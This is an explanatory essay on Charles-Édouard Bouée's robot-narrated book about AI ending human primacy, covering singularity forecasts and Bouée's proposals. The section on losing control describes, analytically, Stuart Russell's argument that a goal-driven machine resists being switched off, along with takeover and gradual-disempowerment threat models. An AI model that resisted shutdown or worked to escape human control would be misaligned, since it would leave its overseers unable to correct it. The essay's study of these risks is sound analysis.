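# Charles-Édouard Bouée's "La chute de l'empire humain" and the case that AI will end human primacy

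## What is "La chute de l'empire humain", and who wrote it?

*La chute de l'empire humain* ("The fall of the human empire") is a short book about artificial intelligence by Charles-Édouard Bouée, a French businessman who was running the consultancy Roland Berger when it came out in 2017. Its narrator is a robot, whose story runs from a summer seminar at an American college in 1956 to 2038, which the book labels "Singularity". The "empire" of the title is human primacy, the position of humans as the most capable beings on Earth and the ones whose decisions determine what happens. Machines could surpass humans in ability without taking control. For example, a machine could be better at diagnosis than every doctor alive and still do only what doctors ask of it.

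Bouée, born in 1969, trained as an engineer at the École Centrale in Paris, added a law degree and a Harvard MBA, and worked as an investment banker at Société Générale before moving into consulting. He joined Roland Berger in 2001, ran its business in China from 2006 and then across Asia, and became chief executive in June 2014. The partners re-elected him in 2018 for another four years, but he announced his resignation in June 2019 and left the post that September. Since then he has mostly been an investor. The World Economic Forum's profile *Charles-Edouard Bouée* describes him as co-founder and managing partner of Alpha Intelligence Capital, a firm that invests in AI companies, and as a senior adviser to Roland Berger.

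So he has a commercial interest in the subject that predates the investment firm. He has advised Balderton Capital, a venture capital fund, since 2017, the year the book came out. Roland Berger sells advice to companies that worry about new technology. In *Owning the future*, an essay on the firm's website, Bouée (2019) cited a forecast of a 200-billion-dollar AI market within ten years, put the share of companies with efficient AI solutions at only 20%, and warned the rest about being left behind. The same essay presented new services for a world of personal AI as part of the firm's "value proposition". According to INSEAD, the French business school, he told students in a January 2018 talk that they would regret it if they had done nothing with AI in ten years' time. Someone in this position gains when readers believe that AI is important and close at hand, but gains much less if they believe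 it will ruin them. The book's title is in fact much gloomier than his articles and interviews.

### The editions

The year of the French edition comes from the author note in Roland Berger's *Forget about doomsday* (2018), an essay Bouée wrote for the firm's magazine. Bloomsbury published the English translation in October 2019 as *The Fall of the Human Empire: Memoirs of a Robot*. Bouée had stepped down as Roland Berger's chief executive a few weeks earlier, but the biography in one bookshop's listing for the book still describes him as "now in his second term". It also lists two earlier books, *China's Management Revolution* (2011) and *Light Footprint Management* (2013). Judging by their titles, neither is about AI.

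Booksellers disagree on some details. The e-book, Perlego's *The Fall of the Human Empire*, has 200 pages and one author. A dealer lists the hardback, Bouée and Roche's *The Fall of the Human Empire* (2020), with 114 pages, a later year and a second author, François Roche. Roche's contribution is unclear. Martinez's *La chute de l'empire humain* (2020) shares the French title but is an unrelated book about humanity as an inheritance that people have a duty to defend.

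A search found no press reviews of either edition, so the book's reception is unclear. The closest result was The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2017), which translates the title as "The Decline of the Human Empire" and then moves from the robot to the prospects of European business, about which Bouée was "very optimistic". This account of the book is based on most of its first chapter, its table of contents, the publisher's summary, and Bouée's own articles and interviews. These sources give the titles of the later chapters but not their plot.

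### A history told by a machine

The robot narrator is called Lucie in some descriptions of the book and Lucy in others, and the publisher's summary includes the question "She – or it?" Lucie speaks in the first person and looks back. Most of the opening chapter, though, is ordinary popular history, with dates, family backgrounds and anecdotes. The narrator appears only for a line or two at a time, as in the remark "He did not create me, but I was his dream", about the British mathematician Alan Turing.

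Because the book is written as a memoir, it presents the events of 2038 as having happened, just like those of 1956. Bouée didn't have to justify them with reasons, and perhaps odds, as he would in a forecast. He also need not share his characters' opinions. Lucie's story is therefore good evidence that he found this future worth imagining, but not that he expected it. The essays and interviews are a better guide to what he expected.

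The book has an introduction, a prologue, five dated chapters and an epilogue set in 2040. "The dream of a few men" takes place at Dartmouth College in 1956. "The end of winter" returns there in 2006, when the college held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 seminar. Researchers use "winter" for the periods when AI disappointed its backers and funding dried up. The remaining chapters are "The Revelation" (2016), "The Golden Age" (2026) and "Singularity" (2038). For the book's first readers, three of the five chapters were about the past and two about the future. The first two chapters are fifty years apart, and the later ones follow at intervals of ten or twelve years.

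These titles are ambiguous. The golden age in the 2026 chapter could be one for people, for machines or for the companies that own the machines. The publisher's summary is little help because it consists largely of questions about how free smart systems will be to make decisions, what place humans will have in a world under robot control, and whether AI is, after the atom bomb, "the second lethal weapon capable of destroying mankind, its inventor". It does name two trends behind the story: the exponential growth of computing power and software that learns by copying the way neurons work.

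"Singularity" usually means a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise the idea, along with a theory of ever-faster technical progress. The Society of Professional Economists' *The AI Economy*, a review of Roger Bootle's book of that name, instead describes the Singularity as the point at which robots reach a general intelligence equal to a human being's and begin to develop outside human control. This definition requires machines only to equal human intelligence, but it includes the loss of human control, while the first leaves open who is in charge afterwards.

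A singularity is easy to confuse with two related ideas, superintelligence and transhumanism. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is a system, whereas a singularity is an event, and one can expect the first without the second, for instance by supposing that superintelligence will arrive slowly enough for people to follow what is happening. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, even to the point of merging with machines. A transhumanist may welcome a singularity as the moment when humans, too, surpass their limits. Lucie's first chapter mentions transhumanism, rather loosely, in a passage about whether machines could reproduce emotions.

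### The summer of 1956

Like most histories of AI, this one begins at Dartmouth. John McCarthy, a young mathematician from a poor immigrant family, invited colleagues to spend part of the summer of 1956 at the college in Hanover, New Hampshire, for a $1,200 fee funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Three others signed the letter of invitation, dated 31 August 1955: Marvin Minsky, who worked on networks of artificial neurons; Nathaniel Rochester, co-designer of IBM's first computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. McCarthy first used the term "artificial intelligence" in this letter.

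Before the guests sit down, the chapter goes back to the world wars. In Lucie's telling, the First World War extended fighting from land and sea to the air and made hardware the strategic weapon, and the Second brought in mathematics and software. Turing and his team break the German navy's Enigma ciphers. John von Neumann calculates the height at which the bombs over Hiroshima and Nagasaki will do the most damage. Researchers at Los Alamos have some of the first computers, while their Soviet rivals compare thousands of calculations done by hand. By 1956 the Cold War is largely a contest in calculating power, and IBM has delivered its first computer, the 701, to the Pentagon before anyone else. This history lays the groundwork for the publisher's comparison of AI with the atom bomb, since in this account the bomb and the thinking machine come out of the same laboratories and partly from the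 same people.

Turing is the chapter's central figure, although he died in 1954, before the seminar. At a dinner at Bell in 1943, he proposes feeding share and commodity prices into a machine and asking it whether to buy or sell. He tells the stunned room that he doesn't want a powerful brain, only an ordinary one like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. He also studies chess, where he estimates that a player has about thirty possible moves at any point, and concludes that a machine could work through a tree of moves and replies much as a player does. This leads him to the idea of a machine that learns, and so becomes its master's student instead of his slave.

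The chapter also describes Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge questions two hidden people by keyboard and has to work out which is the man, but it mistakenly reverses the roles. In the book the computer replaces the woman, who is the deceiver, whereas in Turing's paper the man is the deceiver and the machine replaces him. The pass mark also differs, because Lucie requires the judge to guess wrong more than half the time, while Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

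The chapter presents its argument through three speeches at the seminar. McCarthy complains that computers follow their rules slavishly, which makes the work long and laborious, and says a little intuition would shorten it. People faced with a hard problem take stock of their surroundings, set a goal, and gamble on the approaches that look promising rather than examine every possible solution, and McCarthy believes a machine could do the same. Allen Newell of the Rand Corporation then describes Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics. They first worked it out on index cards and handed one to each member of Newell's family and each of his students, so that each person acted as part of the program. Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, some of them more neatly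 than Russell had. (The chapter mistakenly calls Logic Theorist a language and gives the source as *The Principles of Mathematics*.) Minsky goes furthest. He argues that the brain is a multitude of little machines joined together, and that if some of their processes generate emotions, one should ask how a machine could reproduce those as well.

The chapter presents all this as direct speech without giving a source, so it is probably safest to treat it as dramatisation. Its account of the results is more sober. Some guests stayed only briefly, several disliked applying the word "intelligence" to computers at all, and McCarthy only partly succeeded in having the subject recognised as a major discipline. The seminar did leave a programme of research into machines that learn, master language, reproduce complex decisions and cope with randomness. Bouée's 2018 magazine essay repeats that list almost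 item for item but draws a gentler lesson from the seminar. In the essay, he regrets the name "artificial intelligence" because it led people to imagine a rival to the human mind.

That essay also lets readers check the robot's version of the invitation. In the chapter's version, the scientists argue that "since we can now describe so well the learning mechanisms" of human intelligence, a machine should be able to simulate them. Lucie then scolds them for presumption, because they understood the brain rather poorly. The original, which Roland Berger quotes at length, is more careful. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to proceed "on the basis of the conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The charge of presumption therefore applies mainly to the paraphrase.

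The paraphrase also omits one of the original's aims, to find out how machines could "improve themselves", which bears more directly on a singularity than anything else on the 1955 list. Both versions include the other three items, which are language, abstract concepts and problems that only humans could then solve.

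## Why does the book expect machines to surpass human intelligence?

The argument has three premises: thought is a process a machine can reproduce, computing power grows exponentially, and software can now learn in a way loosely modelled on neurons. Lucie's opening chapter takes the first from Turing and the Dartmouth group. The other two are the trends in the publisher's summary. Together, the three premises support the view that machines will match people. The case for machines going much further needs a fourth premise, that machines will design better machines, which is the idea behind the word "Singularity" in the 2038 chapter's heading.

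### Thought as a process

In the chapter available on Perlego, Turing thinks of the brain as a logical machine with some random elements, and repeatedly tells audiences that a calculator could hold more instructions than a brain and carry them out faster. Speed matters because a machine that thought like a person, but faster, would outthink a person. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, while signals in a mammal's brain travel at about 100 metres per second. Machines can also pass on a skill by copying it, whereas people have to teach one another.

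All this assumes that thought is such a process, which nobody knew in 1955. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) offered it only as a conjecture in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, but Lucie's paraphrase presents it as an achievement. Some changes are natural when an English letter is translated into French and back, but translation alone would hardly explain this one.

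Lucie criticizes the founders for their poor grasp of the brain, which Bouée also mentions in his 2018 essay for Roland Berger. Their ignorance is a reason to expect delay, but it does little to weaken the premise, because a conjecture about what machines can do in principle may be true long before anyone knows how to build such a machine.

A more serious doubt is whether the brain is a computer at all. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who noted that people had compared the brain to a hydraulic machine, then a telephone exchange, then a digital computer. He saw no reason why the latest comparison should last when the others had not. The zoologist Matthew Cobb adds that neurons are not digital and that brains work only by constantly interacting with a body and its surroundings. The best reply is that a machine can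 get the same results by other means, as chess programs do. The premise then becomes weaker, because it claims only that machines can reproduce the results of thought, not thought itself. The weaker premise is still enough for the case against human primacy, since a machine that argues and invents better than people has surpassed them however it works inside.

### Faster computers and software that learns

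McCarthy and his co-signatories suspected that the computers of 1955 were too slow and had too little memory for the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Learning software gets round that obstacle because people no longer have to supply the precise description of intelligence that the 1955 conjecture called for. In an artificial neural network, simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training compares the network's output for an example with the right answer, then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, a network may recognise a tumour in a scan without anyone having written a rule for doing so.

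The four organisers also listed neuron nets, noting that the partial results so far needed more theory. The networks needed better hardware too. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, describes how a shortage of computing power held back tests of early learning machines in the 1960s, including Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron at Cornell. The review also traces ChatGPT to designs from the 1950s and 1960s. So the publisher's two trends are linked, because the software designs depended on hardware that only became available decades later.

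The summary goes too far in describing this software as able to "copy the way neurons in the human brain work". Real synapses vary along a continuum, chemical messengers alter their behaviour, and other kinds of brain cell are also involved. The resemblance is loose and doesn't guarantee that such networks will reach human ability, so we can only find out whether they will by building and testing them.

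### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes under Turing during the Second World War, explained how machines could go from matching people to far surpassing them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people could, and those machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil reprints the passage in his 2005 book but ends the quotation just before that proviso.

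Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first machine needs ten years to design its successor and every later one needs half as long as the one before. The design times are 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 years, however many generations there are. If each generation instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' intelligence, progress continues but slows. Good's reasoning doesn't establish which of these would happen. In 1962, though, Good expected the explosive development by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

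The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity grows beyond any limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The physicist Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied the word to technical progress and the point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the biological improvement of people, and argues that all of them depend on better hardware. Because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge mostly declined to describe what would follow, and used the name to convey that people can't predict the actions of something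 much cleverer than themselves.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. In 2005 he estimated that the power of information technology was doubling about every year and the overall rate of progress every decade. He used the second estimate to derive his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is roughly that if each decade is given the rate it reaches at its end. With smooth growth it is nearer 15,000, which hardly weakens his point. Kurzweil also concedes that an exponential curve never becomes infinite. His singularity is a period of growth so steep that it would look like a break in history to unenhanced humans.

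Ray Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, a forecast he first made in 1999, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence enormously. In his 2024 book, The New Republic reports, he keeps the 2045 date and promises minds extended "many millions-fold". Elsewhere he has put the increase at a billionfold. His record on dates is mixed. In 1990 he correctly predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, but his 2009 forecast that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024 failed. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates are much lower.

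Lucie's opening chapter mentions Turing, von Neumann and Minsky, who was later Kurzweil's mentor, but not Good, Vinge or Kurzweil, and it doesn't explain the choice of 2038. That date falls between Kurzweil's forecasts of 2029 for machines matching people and 2045 for machines far surpassing them. Lucie's history is therefore slower than his forecast if machines only match people in 2038, and faster if they far surpass them. *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, on the French blog Opinions Libres, puts the usual forecast for machines surpassing human level at around 2030 to 2040, so 2038 would not have seemed eccentric to French readers. They could also buy a book with the opposite view that year, Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017).

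Bouée and Kurzweil differ more in tone than in the dates they give. Kurzweil expects future machines to count as human even if they aren't biological, and he allows that biological intelligence may be "thrown from its perch of evolutionary superiority". Bouée's title describes much the same event as the fall of an empire.

### What 22 years of doubling would buy

If computing power keeps doubling from 2016, the year of Lucie's "Revelation", until 2038, the total increase depends heavily on the doubling time. In 1975 Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, settled on two years for the number of transistors on a chip. The usual figure for the speed of chips is eighteen months, and Kurzweil's figure for information technology in general is one year.

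| Doubling time | Doublings, 2016 to 2038 | Computing power multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 11 | 2,048 |
| 18 months | 14.7 | about 26,000 |
| One year | 22 | about 4.2 million |

None of these numbers measures intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2022 study from MIT and the University of Brasília, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil prospecting, chess and Go. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to a score, the top row of the table adds 11 times that amount and the bottom row adds 22 times, so about two thousand times as much computing power produces twice the improvement.

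Linear gains may still be enough. Human ability changes little from one decade to the next, so a machine that improves in equal steps can overtake it, as happened in chess. Garry Kasparov was scornful of chess computers in 1992 and lost to one in 1997. The multiplier doesn't show how many steps remain on a given task.

Estimates of the brain's computing power do not fix a date either. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what all the brain's regions do would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the brain in full would take up to 10¹⁹. A 2008 study co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for a figure ten million times higher still. The lowest and highest of these estimates are 40 doublings apart, which is 80 years at Moore's pace of one doubling every two years. A machine that works differently from the brain might need far less computing power than any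 of these estimates, or more.

### Objections to the curves

Exponential growth always stops somewhere. In 1960 a group at the University of Illinois jokingly predicted from past growth that the human population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a few years, and the date passed last month. Chips are also running into limits. The smallest transistors measure about 0.3 nanometres, and a silicon atom about 0.2. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Tsu-Jae King Liu, an Intel board member and dean of engineering at Berkeley, said the number of transistors in a package was still growing exponentially, but the cost of each had risen in recent generations. Economists at Stanford and MIT calculated that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971.

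Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off, but argues that another then replaces it. Vacuum tubes replaced electromechanical machines, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But this history doesn't guarantee another replacement, and carbon nanotubes, his candidate to succeed silicon, have not taken over.

There is a better answer in one of Bouée's own parables. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it when he comes back. Critics point out that the pads must then stop spreading, but by that time the fish are already dead. For Lucie's history to prove correct, growth has to last only until machines surpass people, and nobody has shown that the limit is below that level. Good's loop might even supply the extra research effort, if machines become able to do the research.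 In an interview for *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity* (2018), published by Bouée's own firm, Roland Berger, the futurist Martin Ford said a near-vertical stretch of progress was possible but not inevitable, which seems about right.

Critics also object that computing power isn't ability. Kurzweil largely agrees, calling computer capacity an enabling factor and saying that software matters more. He expected to get that software by copying the brain, with scanners whose resolution would double every year and working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. But the sharpest non-invasive scans of living brains in 2024 were not appreciably better than those of 2000. Networks that learn from examples have still acquired many of the abilities he hoped for, without a map of the brain. The publisher's trend in learning software is therefore the stronger reply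 to this objection, because it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's scanners.

The charge that forecasters choose convenient curves is harder to answer. To show that progress has accelerated since the origin of life, Kurzweil plotted milestones such as the first cells, the first primates, writing and the personal computer, and found that the intervals between them kept getting shorter. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that his biological milestones mostly lead up to humans, as if evolution had been aiming at them, and that his technical ones omit gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. Kurzweil had anticipated the complaint by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which showed the same pattern. This answers the suspicion that he rigged the list, but hindsight remains a problem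 because everyone who compiles such a list remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past. If the gaps between remembered events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, the acceleration will appear to culminate in the compiler's own time, whenever that is.

The record of computing is much firmer evidence, since it rests on measurements of machines. According to The New Republic, computing power has increased by a factor of 20 quadrillion in 80 years. That is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months, which favours the middle row of the table. Extrapolating from hardware is still a choice, though. Vinge and Kurzweil did so because hardware had a long, smooth record and intelligence had no comparable one.

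## Would humans lose control, and what does Bouée propose?

People could lose their primacy and go on living, as the Romans outlived their empire. "The fall of the human empire" might mean any of four things. Humans could go extinct. They could survive but lose control, so that they cannot change what machines do. They could lose relevance, in which case they may keep their formal authority, but nothing important depends on their work or judgement. Or they could merge with machines so closely that it makes little sense to ask which is in charge, which is roughly what Kurzweil hopes for.

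Loss of control has more support than extinction or merger. The publisher asks what place people will still have "in a world controlled by robots", which assumes that humans lose control but leaves open whether they will still matter. Lucie's opening chapter also suggests a loss of control, since her Turing sees no reason why a machine shouldn't do part of its master's work. Extinction comes up only in the publisher's question about a "second lethal weapon", which is there to sell the book. The summary on Perlego mentions the robot's "long journey with humans" and promises a story about what AI may mean "for both humans and robots", so presumably some humans are still around near the end. Merger has the least support, only Lucie's loose remark about transhumanism.

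### From smarter to in charge

A machine that surpasses people is in charge only if it pursues its own aims or people have handed decisions to it, and only if people cannot take those decisions back.

In Lucie's version of the Dartmouth seminar, Minsky takes up the critics' complaint that a machine has "no ambition, no desire, no objective". He replies that this was easier to believe before anyone understood the biology of the brain. But a machine doesn't need ambition to cause trouble. Almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both make the goal easier to achieve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who later worked with Bouée, gives the example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) of a robot sent out for coffee, which can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off. The argument applies to machines that plan ahead and know that people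 can switch them off, but not to a program that answers one question and stops. Whether machines come to have troublesome aims therefore depends partly on what people choose to build. People have a commercial reason to build machines that plan, since an assistant that waits for instructions at every step saves its owner little work.

Russell also compares people's future position with that of gorillas, whose survival depends on human choices although nobody set out to rule them. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that superior intelligence is harmless without malice. It is weaker as a forecast, because gorillas did not design humans or influence what humans want. People do design their machines and can shape their goals, but this protects people only to the extent that they can specify what they want and check that they got it.

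The other route is for people to hand decisions over to machines, which doesn't require the machines to have any aims. The publisher expects smart systems in homes, factories, administrations, hospitals and the armed forces, where people now make the decisions. Bouée went further in a 2018 lecture at CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai whose international advisory board he sat on, and defined AI as machines making key decisions.

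Handing a decision to AI does no lasting harm while people can still take it back. A hospital can drop a diagnostic program as long as it employs doctors who can read a scan, but after twenty years without practice, they may have lost the skill. The business news site Zawya quoted Russell's fear that AI will "enfeeble our civilisation" until everyone is incapable of everything, as in the film *WALL-E*. Competition can make a decision hard to take back long before people lose their skills. A bank that returns to human traders will lose money to the banks that don't, so its managers may be unable to afford the change even if they are free to make it.

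Jan Kulveit and colleagues base their theory of human decline on this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on their stories. As AI takes over these roles, there is less pressure to treat people well. Votes and property rights remain for a time, but companies that need few workers can spend their profits on changing laws, and governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes have less reason to resist. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be a permanent loss of human influence, and in the worst case extinction, even if everyone involved acts sensibly and every machine does what its owner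 asks.

Some people with obedient and very clever machines would surely ask them how to prevent all this, but good advice wouldn't remove the competition. A company that slowed down on its machine's advice would still lose to one that didn't. The outcome probably depends on whether people would act together while their votes and property still counted for something. Of all the routes, this slow one also fits Bouée's title best, since empires have more often declined over generations than collapsed suddenly.

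### The comparison with the bomb

An atom bomb has no aims of its own and kills when people use it, so controlling it means controlling governments. AI in the hands of an army is much the same kind of danger. Bouée told his CEIBS audience that a future world war might be a fight between two smartphones, since a phone now has the processing power that the American military or its intelligence agencies had in 1984. In the publisher's phrase, though, AI itself might destroy its inventor. For AI to cause human extinction in this way, people would first have to lose control of the machines, and the machines would then also need a reason to kill people or have too little reason to keep them alive.

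Nuclear bombs are also easier for governments to restrain than AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and lock up, whereas anyone can copy a finished program at almost no cost. Training the largest AI systems does take huge numbers of specialised chips, though, and inspectors could count those. A country that gives up bombs loses only military strength, but one that gives up AI would also lose better cancer diagnosis and safer roads. The comparison works best for the rivalry Lucie describes in her pages on the Cold War, in which each side builds because the other might.

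Bouée (2018) argues that people did not stop nuclear technology and never will stop a bad technology. He concludes that AI is certain to come, and in quantity, and that the task is to make the best use of it. The argument appears in *最严峻的挑战正在到来,企业与个人如何避免被淘汰?* (roughly, "The gravest challenge is coming: how can companies and individuals avoid being eliminated?"), the published version of the CEIBS lecture. The text is an edited Chinese transcript, so individual words may be unreliable, but the reasoning is clear enough.

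Bouée's argument also passes over nearly all the options between stopping a technology and accepting it. Nuclear weapons still exist, but only nine states have them, and the total number of warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### "Just another tool"

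Bouée's November 2018 essay for Roland Berger, published under a headline calling AI "just another tool", traces toolmaking back to the first caveman to sharpen a flint and presents AI as the latest way for people to "augment" themselves. He blames the fear of AI on a "Frankenstein complex", the old story in which man's creation defeats him, and responds with benefits he considers indisputable, such as fewer road accidents, more reliable cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. He ends by urging business leaders to demonstrate that men and women are "the masters of their destiny".

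Bouée's optimism in *The Innovator* is hard to reconcile with a book called *The Fall of the Human Empire*. Both date from the same year, so he can't simply have changed his mind after writing the book. The publisher's comparison with the bomb is a clear example of the Frankenstein complex.

The essays and the book could both be sincere, because the dates suggest that they concern different periods. In 2018 Bouée expected the revolution he was describing to arrive within about a decade, which is close to Lucie's "Golden Age" of 2026 and well before her "Singularity" of 2038. He doesn't explain in any of these pieces why the first period would not lead to the second. A less simple possibility is that the robot's story was a warning and the essays describe how to avoid its ending. The appeal to business leaders fits that reading, since nobody needs to demonstrate what is already certain. But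 the doomsday scenarios Bouée mentions in the essay are ones in which AI destroys jobs or gets at personal data for malicious use, and they don't include machines that outrank people, the subject of his book.

He was less certain in the CEIBS lecture. He described a discussion among 25 people at Davos that January about whether AI would be good or bad for the individual. They reached no clear answer, except that people everywhere seemed afraid of what AI would do to their jobs, their wealth and their children's future. Bouée himself thought a world with AI was better than one without it, but he was unsure whether AI would be good for individuals on balance.

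The claim that AI is a tool holds as long as people can judge what it produces. A flint does nothing when its owner puts it down, and the owner decides what to cut. In Shanghai, Bouée defined AI as a machine that makes key decisions, and such a machine is a tool only in the sense that a general is a tool of the state. Bouée hopes that machines will augment human intelligence rather than challenge it, and chess offers a small test of that hope. For some years after Kasparov's defeat, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Programs then improved until the human partner had little or nothing to add.

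### An AI of one's own

Bouée's main proposal is the portable AI, a personal AI that its owner controls and that acts only for them. He traces the idea to Kenny Hirschhorn, head of strategy at the telephone company Orange, who held up a mobile phone in January 2000 and called it "the remote control of your life". In the lecture, Bouée used "remote control" to describe the power that large internet companies have over their users from behind the scenes. In his view, people would have control themselves if the machine worked for them.

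He describes the device most fully in a column for *AI think, therefore AI am* (2018), an issue of Roland Berger's magazine. It might be a box in the living room, a program on a phone or a chip pinned to a lapel, and a mobile operator could supply it. The owner's data is stored in a private cloud. The device carries no advertising, and in the lecture Bouée suggests a monthly fee instead. Because the supplier earns nothing from selling attention or data, owners can give the device access to everything, and it soon has a much fuller picture of them than today's service providers, each of which holds only a little of their data.

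The machine then acts on the information it has. Its owner only has to wish for a holiday, and the AI compares the family's calendars, looks up the school holidays, picks a destination and books it. To arrange a ride home, the AI finds a driver and checks their licence and record, while the driver's own device handles the other side of the deal, so no ride-hailing company is needed. Similarly, Bouée expected Amazon to shrink to a delivery business and search engines to become suppliers of data. He thought the big platforms could not sell such a device themselves, since it would destroy the advertising and commission income they depend on. He also thought their data would not protect them, because information about people's tastes soon goes out of date.

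Bouée calls the result "human augmented intelligence." In the November essay, he adds that it will end fake news by checking every source instantly, and will free workers from repetitive tasks so they can do more creative ones.

Charging users a subscription would remove much of the conflict of interest that arises when advertisers fund a service. But whoever supplies the device would become the new intermediary and would know more about each customer than Google ever did. Bouée suggests a telephone company for this role. The owner's control would also be rather limited. Someone whose AI books a holiday "in the blink of an eye" can cancel the booking but hasn't chosen it, and people who save time this way will rarely check the AI's choices. Portable AI would take power from the platforms, but it would also speed up the transfer of everyday decisions from people to machines.

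### Norms, training and the World Economic Forum

Bouée's other proposals are for institutions. In the 2017 interview he wanted Europe to establish "the right norms" for AI, and described the American companies as racing each other. His norms are a way for Europe to compete rather than a call for restraint. He counted it as good news that Europe had no digital giants of its own, because this meant it would put no limits on new AI applications. He also said Europe could fail only by not understanding what was going on, which leaves out the possibility of understanding it well and losing control anyway.

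Bouée wanted business leaders to promote augmented intelligence within their companies through personnel policy, internal communication and training. Training helps people use machines, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will still want to employ them. In his 2019 essay for Roland Berger, Bouée describes a company of the future in which highly qualified colleagues do the core work and outside suppliers do more and more of the rest. He had already conceded that machines can take on language, reasoning, judgement and decision-making. The essay leaves human consultants boldness, creativity, empathy and situational intelligence, but a superintelligence would take over those as well.

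The World Economic Forum's project *Positive AI Economic Futures* came closer to the book's subject. Russell and Bouée launched it in April 2020 as members of the Forum's Global AI Council, according to *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021). More than 150 people, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the science-fiction writer Ken Liu, took part in workshops and interviews. Their task was to describe a desirable future in which machines outperform humans at essentially every task. In one survey, the median expert gave machines a 50% chance of reaching that level within 45 years.

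The participants came up with six futures. In one, countries share the proceeds of a world economy ten times larger. In another, large companies develop AI for everyone's benefit without holding excessive power. In three others, people move into new professions, keep only the safer and more satisfying jobs, or live on a universal basic income and find meaning in unpaid activities. In the last, society decides against excessive automation and taxes it. The participants disagreed sharply about basic income. Some welcomed it as freedom from drudgery, while others called it an admission of failure because it assumes most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute.

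All six proposals respond to people losing relevance, but they depend on people still being in control, because somebody has to levy the automation tax and rewrite company law. Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, warns that human skills could lose so much value that a few billionaires own everything important. The suggested remedy is redistribution, but by then the billionaires would be well placed to block it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this difficulty, and it is a reason to set up such policies early.

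It is unclear how much of the project was Bouée's work. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, credits the inaugural workshop to Russell and Jeanmaire, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Catenacci names seven contributors to the final report, and Bouée isn't one of them.

### Power over companies and power over machines

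Together, Bouée's proposals would shift power from large companies to their customers and, with luck, their workers. That matters for the slow route to human decline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and a portable AI is close to that. It would help people bargain as consumers, but that help is of limited use to someone who has lost their income.

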